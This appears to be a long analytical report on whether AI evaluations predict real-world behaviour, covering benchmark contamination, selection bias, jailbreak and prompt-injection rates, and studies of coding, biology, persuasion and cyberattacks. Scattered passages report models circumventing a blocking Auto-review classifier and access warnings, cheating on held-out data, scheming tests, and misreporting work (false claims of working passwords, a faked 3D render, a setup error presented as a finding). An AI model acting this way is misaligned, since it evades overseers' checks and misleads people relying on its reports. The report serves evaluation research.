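Later users may behave differently from early users because they have heard what the tool can do. Developers react earlier, because they see the test results before release and want better ones. If they train on a test or use it to choose among candidate models, the fresh-test condition fails.

### Training on the test

A developer can train on a test by accident, because people post benchmark questions and answers on the same web where developers collect training data. An agent that can browse may also find a leaked answer during the test. Anthropic blocked such leaks on 11 BrowseComp problems that Claude Opus 4.6 had answered correctly, then reran the problems, and the model still solved eight.

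*Benchmark Contamination*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two other checks. Anthropic filtered out coding problems the model might have memorised, and the model kept its lead over other models however strict the filter was. Anthropic also tested models on altered versions of questions about scientific charts. All the models scored slightly higher on the altered questions, whereas memorisation would have lowered their scores. Such checks get harder as a benchmark ages, because people keep republishing the textbooks and figures it draws on.

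Training on similar questions can also raise a score. Chatbot Arena is a public site where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained models on different amounts of Arena data. The win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the same kind of prompts, rose from 23.5 percent with no Arena data to 49.9 percent when Arena data made up 70 percent of the training mix.

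Whether that improvement is real depends on what the score is used to predict. A developer whose customers send prompts like those on the Arena should see much of it after release, but the score overstates the gain in general quality.

### Choosing the luckiest candidate

Choosing the candidate with the best test score can make its failure rate look lower than it is, even if nobody trains on the test, as in the earlier example of ten equally good candidates. This bias grows with the number of candidates and shrinks as the test gets longer. If ten candidates all have a true failure rate of 2 percent and each faces 1,000 items, the lowest measured rate will average about 1.3 percent.

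| Candidates, all with a true rate of 2% | Items each | Expected score of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1.8% |

Testing several models can change a release decision. If the developer allows at most 15 failures in 1,000 tests, a model with a true failure rate of 2 percent has about a 15 percent chance of passing. If the developer tests ten such models, the chance that at least one passes is about 81 percent.

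These figures assume that chance affects each candidate's score independently. Candidates with similar training that are tested on the same items will tend to fail on the same ones, which makes the bias smaller. Some of the winner's lead may also reflect a real difference between the candidates. In this example, chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 0.44 percentage points. If the candidates' true rates varied by the same amount, about half of the winner's lead over the average would remain in a second test.

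Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could test many versions privately on Chatbot Arena and withdraw the scores they didn't want. Meta tested 27 in one month before it released Llama 4. When the researchers simulated choosing the best of ten versions, the expected score rose by about 100 points, enough to raise a model's share of the votes against an equal opponent from 50 to about 64 percent. They also note that the version on the leaderboard might not be the one the public gets. They want the site to publish every score and limit how many versions a company can test at once. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena.

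### Held-out tests and tests built after training

The usual remedy is to use one set of test items to choose the model and another, called a held-out set, to report its score. This works the first time, but if the developer sees a poor score and picks a different candidate, the held-out set has become part of the selection.

AI agents now do some of this research and can break the rule themselves. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent has five hours to improve a small model's score on a benchmark. A second model checks for cheating, such as training on the held-out data, and gives cheaters a score of zero.

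A developer can also write the test after training ends, so that the model cannot have trained on it. OpenAI did this for two of GPT-6 Astra's alignment tests. One concerns Auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second model blocks commands it classifies as unsafe. Each run begins just after Auto-review has refused a request. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 percent of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did. In the other test, the model receives a warning from the system it is working in, such as an access error. Sol looked for a way around the warning in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent.

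The honeypot test is a less clear case. OpenAI says it didn't build training tasks to match the test, but did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions when they came up in other training tasks. The test therefore shows whether the effect of that training carries over to a new situation, which is closer to what a developer wants to know than whether the model behaves well in situations it was trained on.

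Even new test items can miss dangers, because the people who design the training often design the tests too, and a danger that nobody on the team thought of will be missing from both. The honeypot test also concentrates on a weakness that OpenAI already knew about from the Hugging Face incident. A new model could do far better on that test and be no safer overall if its weaknesses lie elsewhere. And once the developer has studied a test's results and adjusted its training, the test is no longer new, because the next model has in effect been prepared for it.

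### Release as a filter

Even a fresh test is hard to check against what happens after release, because developers act on the results. If a model does badly, the developer may hold it back or change it, so nobody learns whether the original would have done harm.

Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases them, so the records contain no outcomes for people judges considered too risky to release.

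D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, uses small loans to illustrate the problem. He helped a company assess whether software could improve on its loan officers' decisions. He could check repayment when the officers had approved a loan that the software would have rejected, but not when they had rejected one that it would have approved, because that loan was never made.

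The same asymmetry applies to release rules. Suppose a developer has tested 20 models and released 14, of which two caused serious problems. It can check what a stricter rule would have done by seeing which of the 14 the rule would have stopped. But if a looser rule would have let through three more models, between two and five of the 17 (12 to 29 percent) would have caused serious problems, and the developer can't narrow that range from its release records.

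Reweighting doesn't help if the developer holds back every model of some kind, because there are no outcomes for that kind to give more weight to. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that the standard corrections often fail for selective labels even when the records include everything the decision-makers knew. They propose filling in some of the missing outcomes with the experts' own judgement where experts consistently agree. For a release test, this would mean treating the held-back models as dangerous, which assumes that the test was right.

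Medical researchers call a related problem verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. Suppose 100 patients have a disease and a quick test flags 60 of them. Doctors order the definitive test for everyone flagged but for only one in ten of the rest. They confirm 64 cases, 60 of them flagged by the quick test, so the quick test seems to catch 94 percent of cases when it catches only 60 percent. A developer can overestimate its pre-release tests in the same way if, after release, it looks hardest for the kinds of misbehaviour those tests had already found.

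A warning can also prevent the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness in time to prevent it. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. If those protections work, the jailbreaks will fail after release. Someone comparing the test results with later events might then count the findings as false alarms, even though they led OpenAI to add the protections.

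### What could still show that a test is informative

The clearest evidence comes from releases made despite a bad test result. For example, OpenAI's internal monitoring of GPT-5.6 Sol confirmed the simulation's forecast of more serious oversteps, and the expert testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update were right. These cases mostly involve failures that a company is willing to risk, so they provide little evidence about tests for catastrophic failures.

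Developers can also check whether released models with worse scores behaved worse in use. Releasing only the models that score well weakens this comparison because their scores are similar. For example, if test scores and behavior in use have a correlation of 0.6 across all candidates and both follow a bell curve, releasing only the better-scoring half reduces the correlation among released models to about 0.41. A fairly good test can therefore show a weak correlation after release.

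Different decision-makers can reveal some of the missing outcomes. Lakkaraju and colleagues use the fact that some judges release more defendants than others. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) similarly relies on cases reaching decision-makers almost by chance, so one may have accepted a person whom another would have turned away. D'Amour describes a newer result for trials that compare two sets of rules. In lending, combining the repayments seen under the strict rules with the defaults seen under the lenient ones can leave fewer unknown cases than using the outcomes from either set of rules alone.

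This method is hard to apply to whole models because companies don't draw them from a common pool. It is more practical for filters, because a developer could randomly assign low-risk requests to a strict filter or a looser one and see what the strict one would have blocked.

If a developer fixes a problem before release, a correct warning about it can look wrong. To avoid this, the developer can forecast what would happen if it released the model unchanged, for example that 40 in 100,000 responses would show the problem. It can then replay conversations from after the release through both the old and fixed versions to see whether the problem would have appeared in real use and how much the fix reduced it.

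For medical tests, a weaker check is whether progress on one test predicts progress on others, which is easier than predicting what happens to patients. OpenAI reports that progress on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians, predicts progress on other tests much better than progress on the older HealthBench tests does. Astra scored 4.2 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional and 1.3 points higher on the original HealthBench.

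### When users react to the model

The no-reaction condition fails when a new model changes what users ask for. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default might charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In ordinary machine learning, a model faces a fixed mix of cases. Perdomo and colleagues let the mix depend on the model. If θ stands for the model, D(θ) is the mix of cases that follows from using it, and the quantity to minimise is the performative risk:

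PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on cases drawn from D(θ)

A developer who retrains whenever the mix changes may eventually reach a stable point, where the model is the best one for the mix it produces. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to such a point if the loss function is well behaved and the mix is not too sensitive to changes in the model, but otherwise it may never converge.

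A stable model may not have the lowest possible risk. In the paper's simplest example, a coin becomes more likely to land heads when the forecast for heads is higher. With one choice of numbers, a forecast of 75 percent is stable because it makes the true chance exactly 75 percent. A forecast of 83 percent raises the true chance only to about 77 percent, but its average squared error is lower because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

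For an AI release, θ is the new model and D(θ) is the mix of requests people give it. Someone who let the old model draft emails may let a more capable one send them. A customer who checked every line of the old model's code may stop checking and give the new one a whole project. Either change can raise the overall failure rate, as adding hard prompts did in the earlier worked example.

There is little direct evidence on whether users change their requests in response to new models, because developers seldom publish how those requests change. When OpenAI simulated Astra's internal coding work, models reasoned about grading and monitoring more often than in its earlier measurement for GPT-5.6. OpenAI took this as a sign that the conversations themselves had changed, but doesn't say whether employees changed their requests because of the newer models.

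The theory also assumes that a model produces the same mix no matter when its developer releases it. But users take time to learn what a model can do, and they copy one another, so the mix can keep changing even if the product doesn't.

Published results can change how people use a model. The model in the earlier worked example fails on 10 percent of hard prompts and 0.1 percent of ordinary ones. Suppose users submit more hard prompts when the published failure rate is low, so that the share of hard prompts is 2 percent minus four times the published rate.

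| Published failure rate | Share of hard prompts | Failure rate that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11% | 1.56% | 0.25% |
| 0.25% | 0.98% | 0.20% |
| 0.20% | 1.21% | 0.22% |
| 0.21% | 1.15% | 0.21% |

The first forecast was accurate only until people acted on it, because their reactions changed the mix. If the developer keeps publishing the latest rate, the forecasts settle at about 0.21 percent, the only forecast that stays accurate after people read it.

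The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this kind of feedback made published economic forecasts invalid. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field, recounts the reply that a correct forecast can exist if small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate forecasts of such events are always possible and can be found efficiently, but he also shows that they are often undesirable. In the table, the forecast that comes true is nearly twice the original failure rate. A developer that cares about its users would rather warn them about hard prompts and keep the rate low, even if the warning then looks exaggerated.

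### Attackers who try again

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats attacks on a model as another case of people changing its inputs in response to it. Unlike other users, attackers search for contexts where the model fails, so its average performance on ordinary requests is almost no help in predicting what they will find.

A fixed set of jailbreaks measures resistance only to known attacks. 0DIN, which keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks, found that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5, though it had little time to test Fable 5. The trend is good evidence that Anthropic is blocking known methods, but it can't show how long someone would need to find a new one. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies says that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve.

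Adaptive tests come closer to this. In OpenAI's version, an automated attacker converses with the model and changes its approach based on the answers. If the attacker has n attempts, the model gets credit only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. OpenAI used attackers that differed from those in Astra's training, and Astra still did better than earlier models.

The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate per attempt. A prompt injection attack hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, tried 1,810 prompt injections on a version of Astra with its safeguards on. In an average scenario, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 percent, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

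If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, these results would imply the following rates:

| Attempts | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| 15 (reported) | 8.5% | 27.0% |
| 100 | 45% | 88% |

Astra's result could be reported as 0.6 percent for a single attempt or 45 percent over 100 attempts. Its advantage over Sol also shrinks as the number of attempts grows. An attacker is about 3.5 times as likely to succeed against Sol as against Astra on a single attempt, but only about twice as likely over 100.

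The real figures for 100 attempts could be much lower, because attempts at the same scenario aren't independent. For example, attacks might always succeed on the first attempt in 8.5 percent of scenarios and never succeed in the rest, and then 100 attempts would still succeed in only 8.5 percent. A single figure isn't enough to tell this case from one where attempts are independent, so developers should publish success rates for several numbers of attempts, as OpenAI does for 1, 10 and 15. Even those rates cover only the attacks in the test. Gray Swan's attacks came from contests held no later than April 2026, months before Astra's release, so their writers couldn't have adapted them to Astra.

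On OpenAI's own prompt-injection test, which counts each attack separately, robustness rose from 96.23 percent to 99.79 percent, leaving about one successful attack in 480. This result isn't directly comparable with the 8.5 percent figure because the tests use different attacks and count them differently. If one in 480 attempts succeeded and attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have about an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

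Another approach is to estimate what a successful attack would cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four leading models by the price of a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that cost less than an estimated 14,000 dollars. Prices for the four models differed by a factor of more than 100. It is easier to relate a price than a percentage to a particular attacker. But a criminal group could afford 14,000 dollars, and the price falls for everyone else if somebody publishes the method.

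Skilled testers had already had more success jailbreaking Sol. According to Penligent, a security company, OpenAI's system card reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI tested the model later and with a limited budget. Together they show that a failure to find a jailbreak means little unless readers know who tested the model and for how long.

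### Fable 5 and the case for fast repair

Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its staff, outside companies, the US government and the UK AI Security Institute spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards. Anthropic reports that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any model it had deployed before, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

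Within days of Fable 5's launch, researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that an Amazon study described how to prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to supply an exploit. On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

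The pre-release tests may have been accurate about what they measured. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls the bypass an alleged narrow jailbreak, and Anthropic had said only that nobody had found a universal one. But that result didn't show that users would be unable to get this kind of help, which was what mattered to a government worried about cyberattacks.

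Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that requiring models to have no jailbreaks would stop every frontier model release. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process. On this view, developers should make attacks difficult, keep testing after release and fix weaknesses quickly. OpenAI describes a similar routine for GPT-5.6. It used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on powerful AI chips to search for universal jailbreaks, planned to continue automated attacks throughout deployment, and says it reproduces, fixes and retests reported jailbreaks.

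This is a reasonable standard for harms that need sustained help, because an attacker may lose access before finishing. Its value depends on how quickly the developer repairs jailbreaks. If people find two new jailbreaks a month and each takes 15 days to repair, an average of one will be open at any time. If repair takes three days, the average falls to 0.2. The calculation leaves out jailbreaks that nobody reports, which stay open until the developer finds them or happens to block them with another change.

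Fixes can also make a model less useful. Anthropic's fix for Fable 5 was a new filter that, according to The Decoder, rejects harmless programming tasks more often.

The standard also requires someone to act on the reports. In July, a security researcher reported ways around the protections on Anthropic's chatbots, according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site. In December he said that a jailbreak still worked and that the company wasn't answering his emails. This is one researcher's account, but outsiders have little else to go on if developers don't publish how long their repairs take. AI Frontiers calls for effective channels for outside researchers to report what they find.

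Relying on fast repair is least convincing where a single successful attack could be catastrophic. If an attacker has already obtained what they need to make a dangerous pathogen, blocking the jailbreak the next day doesn't take the information back. A developer also can't repair a model whose weights people have already downloaded. In those cases the evidence before release has to be much stronger and come from testers with as much time, money and skill as the attackers the developer fears.

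## Do capability scores predict effects in the world?

Predicting an effect from a capability score requires estimating how much the model helps the people who use it, and then what change that help produces, such as faster software releases or more crime. For example, a model that solves hard coding problems makes a company more productive only if the company's programmers get more done with it, and a jailbreak does harm only if the attacker can use the answer.

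### Why two sound results may not combine

Reynolds warned that two well-supported steps may not support a conclusion when combined, because the first study has to end where the second begins. He lists five things that must match between the two studies.

| What must match | Example of a mismatch in legal work |
|---|---|
| Object: what was studied | A model alone, then a search product whose output a lawyer reviews |
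| Population: which cases, and how they were chosen | Short exam-style questions, then clients' open-ended requests |
| Conditions: prompts, tools and instructions | Supplied documents, then a live database |
| Outcome: what was recorded | Correct answers, then errors left in the final memo |
| Period: the dates and versions covered | Last year's model, then this year's |

If one of them differs, someone has to show that the difference doesn't matter, or measure its effect.

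Companies that sell legal research tools skipped this step. They advertised the tools as free of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) because the answers drew on databases of real law. One promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations." In a preregistered study that Reynolds discusses, Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17 percent of queries. The Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent. The companies had assumed that a reliable database would produce reliable answers, but a tool can find a real case and still misreport what the court decided.

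A prediction can fail even when all five things match. Suppose two systems each draft 1,000 memos, and the one with the higher benchmark score makes fewer errors. In a second study of the same memos, lawyers catch 90 percent of all errors.

| System | Drafts with an error | Errors left, if lawyers catch 90% of each system's | Errors actually left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 50 | 5 | 25 |
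| Lower score | 200 | 20 | 0 |

In this invented case, the weaker system's errors are all made-up citations, which the lawyers always catch. The stronger system tends to leave out an important case, and the lawyers catch only half of these omissions. Across both systems they catch 225 of the 250 errors, so the 90 percent figure is correct, but the final memos are worse when the lawyers use the higher-scoring system. To combine the two studies, an evaluator needs a separate catch rate for each system.

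A law firm can avoid the chain by measuring errors in its own reviewed memos. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local study takes the place of the benchmark. The study supports a claim about that firm's work, but it doesn't show that the model is good at law in general.

### Apollo's early-warning tests

Results on one test can also be an unreliable guide to results on another. In May 2024 Apollo built tests of two skills it thought a model would need to scheme: reasoning about its own situation and keeping track of what other people know. Apollo based its assessment in GPT-4o's system card on these tests. In December it published tests of scheming itself, in which a model discovers that its goal conflicts with what its developers or users want.

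Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares skill tests with scheming tests on 22 models, with 100 runs of each test per model. The skill tests had low to medium power to predict the scheming scores, depending on the analysis. The easy versions of the skill tests were somewhat useful, but the hard ones were uninformative or misleading.

The easy and hard versions of the tests differed in how many hints they gave. In one skill test, the model had to write an email containing a word that a filter blocked. The easy version explained the filter and named the file that controlled it. The hard version gave no hint, so the model had to notice that something was altering its output. Even very capable models often didn't check for this and scored zero. A model could therefore fail the hard skill tests and still do well on the hard scheming tests, so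 a developer waiting for the skill score to rise would get its warning too late.

The two sets also measured somewhat different things. Skill test scores correlated strongly with general ability (0.82), but scheming test scores correlated less (0.41, not statistically significant). Apollo thinks this is because scheming depends partly on a model's inclinations. It calls the analysis less rigorous than a published paper, but considers the predictive power clearly too low for high-stakes decisions. It recommends testing directly for the ability of concern where possible.

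### Software: faster tests, slower programmers

METR ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools between February and June 2025. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on mature open-source projects, where they had worked for an average of five years. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

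Developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI, so a two-hour task took about two hours and 23 minutes. Domenic, a participant, gives the 95 percent confidence interval as 2 to 40 percent longer. The developers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had. Surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them may therefore show a saving when AI actually slowed them down.

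In the trial, the models didn't speed up people who already knew the code very well. That doesn't mean the models were bad at coding, and a newcomer to the same project might have gained more.

METR began a follow-up experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) calls the results unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI. Those who gain most from AI have the most reason to refuse. Suppose AI saves half of all developers 30 percent of their time and the other half 5 percent, for an average of 17.5 percent. If four-fifths of the first group refuse, the measured average will be only about 9 percent.

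*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that AI made tasks 6 percent faster overall. The estimate was 12 percent for tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially, and 25 percent for the developer who seemed to gain most. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) points out that METR did not conclude that the follow-up showed an 18 percent productivity boost, although some people reported it that way. The slowdown measured in early 2025 is a poor guide to current tools. The true speedup by late 2025 was probably larger than the data suggest, but this experiment can't establish its size.

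Another METR study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), compared SWE-bench Verified scores with the judgement of project maintainers, who decide whether to accept code. The benchmark counts a patch as correct if it passes the project's automated tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, they would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

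The reviewers also looked at 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore reports each model's acceptance rate as a share of 68 percent, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted scores 50. This adjusts for disagreement among maintainers, which would otherwise lower the models' scores.

The maintainers rejected patches because they didn't fix the problem, broke other code or were poorly written. Some of these faults are easy to repair, but the agents couldn't revise their work after a reviewer's comments, as a human contributor would. The estimate of half therefore applies to first drafts. Automated tests can also be too strict, so SWE-bench scores can be too low on some tasks as well as too high on others. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that a project's tests often check for one particular solution and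 may fail a different one that works.

### Biology: novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the main biology trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The main outcome was whether each participant completed a whole series of laboratory tasks.

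In the trial, 5.2 percent of people with models completed the series, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. Only nine people completed it in total, so the difference is about one person. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks gives an estimate that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The models of that time scored well on written biology tests, but it would have been wrong to predict from those scores that novices would become competent in the laboratory. The models may still have helped them somewhat.

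The written tests and the trial differ in three of Reynolds' five fields. The object changes from a model to a novice using one, the conditions from written questions to physical work, and the outcome from correct answers to completed experiments. The period also differs if the result is applied to GPT-6 Astra, which came out more than a year after the trial. OpenAI rated Astra High in biology based on tests, and this trial neither confirms nor contradicts that rating.

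### Persuasion: the conversation that has to happen first

Persuasion studies already measure effects on people, so predicting real-world effects from them seems to take fewer steps than predicting from tests of coding or biology. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than world-championship debaters and professional canvassers, even when the humans chose their issues, did research in advance and could earn bonuses of £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to charity.

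The AI's advantage came from supplying more information faster. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. This advantage therefore depends on people's willingness to read long replies, and paid participants may be more willing than voters.

The persuasive effects can also last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour as well as opinions.

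Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the persuasion has to fit into ordinary chatbot use. The preregistered experiment, published in November, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up.
- Another used an unmodified chatbot.
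- The rest used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

| | Change in standard deviations | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation reproduced the earlier findings, so the small effect of covert argument doesn't mean this AI was a weak persuader. The effect was probably small partly because most people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, which gave it few chances to argue. Hidden arguments may also be less persuasive because the chatbot can't press its point. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy, because a chatbot can't make users stay in an openly persuasive conversation.

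A small average effect could still matter if many people use the chatbot. With 10 million users, a shift in opinion of one percentage point would mean about 100,000 people changing sides. But an effect of 0.034 standard deviations is hard to distinguish from zero in a study of this size, and the experiment covered only one policy. Its results are stronger evidence against a large effect from covert argument than for a small effect of any particular size.

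Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful for a campaign, but much smaller than the difference in the cost of producing the text.

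Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and says that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not led to persuasion in the world. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because a campaign that used AI successfully would have little reason to announce it, and a shift of one or two points is hard to see in election results. Still, the lack of visible cases is evidence against very large effects.

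### Cybersecurity: a network with nobody defending it

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The designers had hardened the network and hadn't planted a way in. But nobody defended it during the attacks, the models ran without safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

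Each of these differences makes the simulation easier than a real attack by an ordinary customer. A real company may notice an intruder and cut off access, and the model's safeguards may block the request or alert the developer. The simulation is therefore evidence of what the models can do against a network like this one, but it doesn't measure how often attacks on companies would succeed.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one of the best-documented cases of real use. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The attackers got into only a small number of their targets. Claude sometimes said it had working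 passwords when it didn't, so the attackers had to check its results.

That campaign shows that criminals and spies don't have to wait for a model that can do everything. It also shows how a fault in the model can slow an attack. A simulation with a clear measure of success may not reveal this delay, because it simply scores a false claim of success as a failure.

Cyber incidents overall have been flat since Claude Fable 5's release in June, according to data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress (linked in Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026). The data cover only about four months since the release, and several explanations fit. Safeguards may be stopping attackers, defenders may be using the same models to fix weaknesses first, or attackers may need more time to change their methods. An incident count that isn't weighted by severity also treats a stolen email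 account and a hospital shutdown alike.

If safeguards are the main reason, the delay may be short. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model scored about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters. If the gap stays the same, attackers could have a model with abilities like the September Astra's, but without its safeguards, by the spring of 2027.

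### Do results from older models still hold?

Most of these comparisons involve models that developers have since replaced, and such results can go out of date quickly. The Remote Labor Index, for example, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and count it as a success only if it's at least as good. When the benchmark came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Fable 5.

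Part of the increase may come from the test setup rather than the models, because the newer models had better scaffolds and a second agent that criticised their work before they handed it in. Customers can use such setups too, so the increase still helps show what AI can do for a client.

The center also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent, which it had adjusted to match human verdicts on earlier models.

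| Model | Success rate according to people | According to the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, used to adjust the judge | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge mostly ranked the models correctly but greatly overstated how good the new ones were. In one project, GPT-5.5 passed off a picture from an image generator as a rendering of its 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D file. As models improve, their mistakes can become harder for an automated grader to catch, so the same-measurement condition can fail when developers most want to know how much has changed.

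In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested six newer models on its own work, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. In October the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and the work on every task would still have needed revision. In one task, Astra set a limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported those failures as a finding about the models.

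In November, Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general capability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard. So the gap METR found between older models' benchmark scores and their finished work still exists in current models, at least for this one organisation's work.

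Epoch's average also leaves out some progress. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks once models can do them keeps the score low even as models do more of the job.

This also suggests why effects can lag behind scores and then arrive quickly. Suppose a job has ten steps, the model must get all of them right, and its mistakes are independent:

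| Success rate on each step | Chance that the whole job needs no correction |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a model's benchmark score rises from 80 to 90 percent, someone still has to check and repair most of the jobs. The smaller rise from 90 to 99 percent may let a company hand the job over to the model.

### Which gaps come from the model?

A better model can close a gap only if the model's own shortcomings cause it.

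| Area | What the model lacks | What depends on people and institutions | Has the gap narrowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Code that maintainers would accept, not only code that passes tests | Time spent giving instructions and checking, and how well people already know the code | Probably, since the early-2025 slowdown seems to have ended |
| Biology | Unclear from the trial | Practical skill and access to a laboratory | Unknown for models after mid-2025 |
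| Persuasion | Little, given an attentive listener | Whether people start and continue the conversation | Not visibly |
| Cybersecurity | Reliable reports of its own success, at least in the 2025 campaign | Defenders, safeguards and attackers' choices | Yes in simulations, not visibly in incident counts |
| Freelance and office work | Judgement on open-ended tasks | How much checking a client will accept | Yes, but most work still falls short |

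The effects of the model and of the people using it can't always be separated. A programmer spends less time checking code from a model that makes fewer mistakes, so improving the model can also reduce work that seemed to depend only on the person. This applies much less to persuasion, because even a more convincing chatbot can change someone's views on economic policy only if that person brings up the subject.

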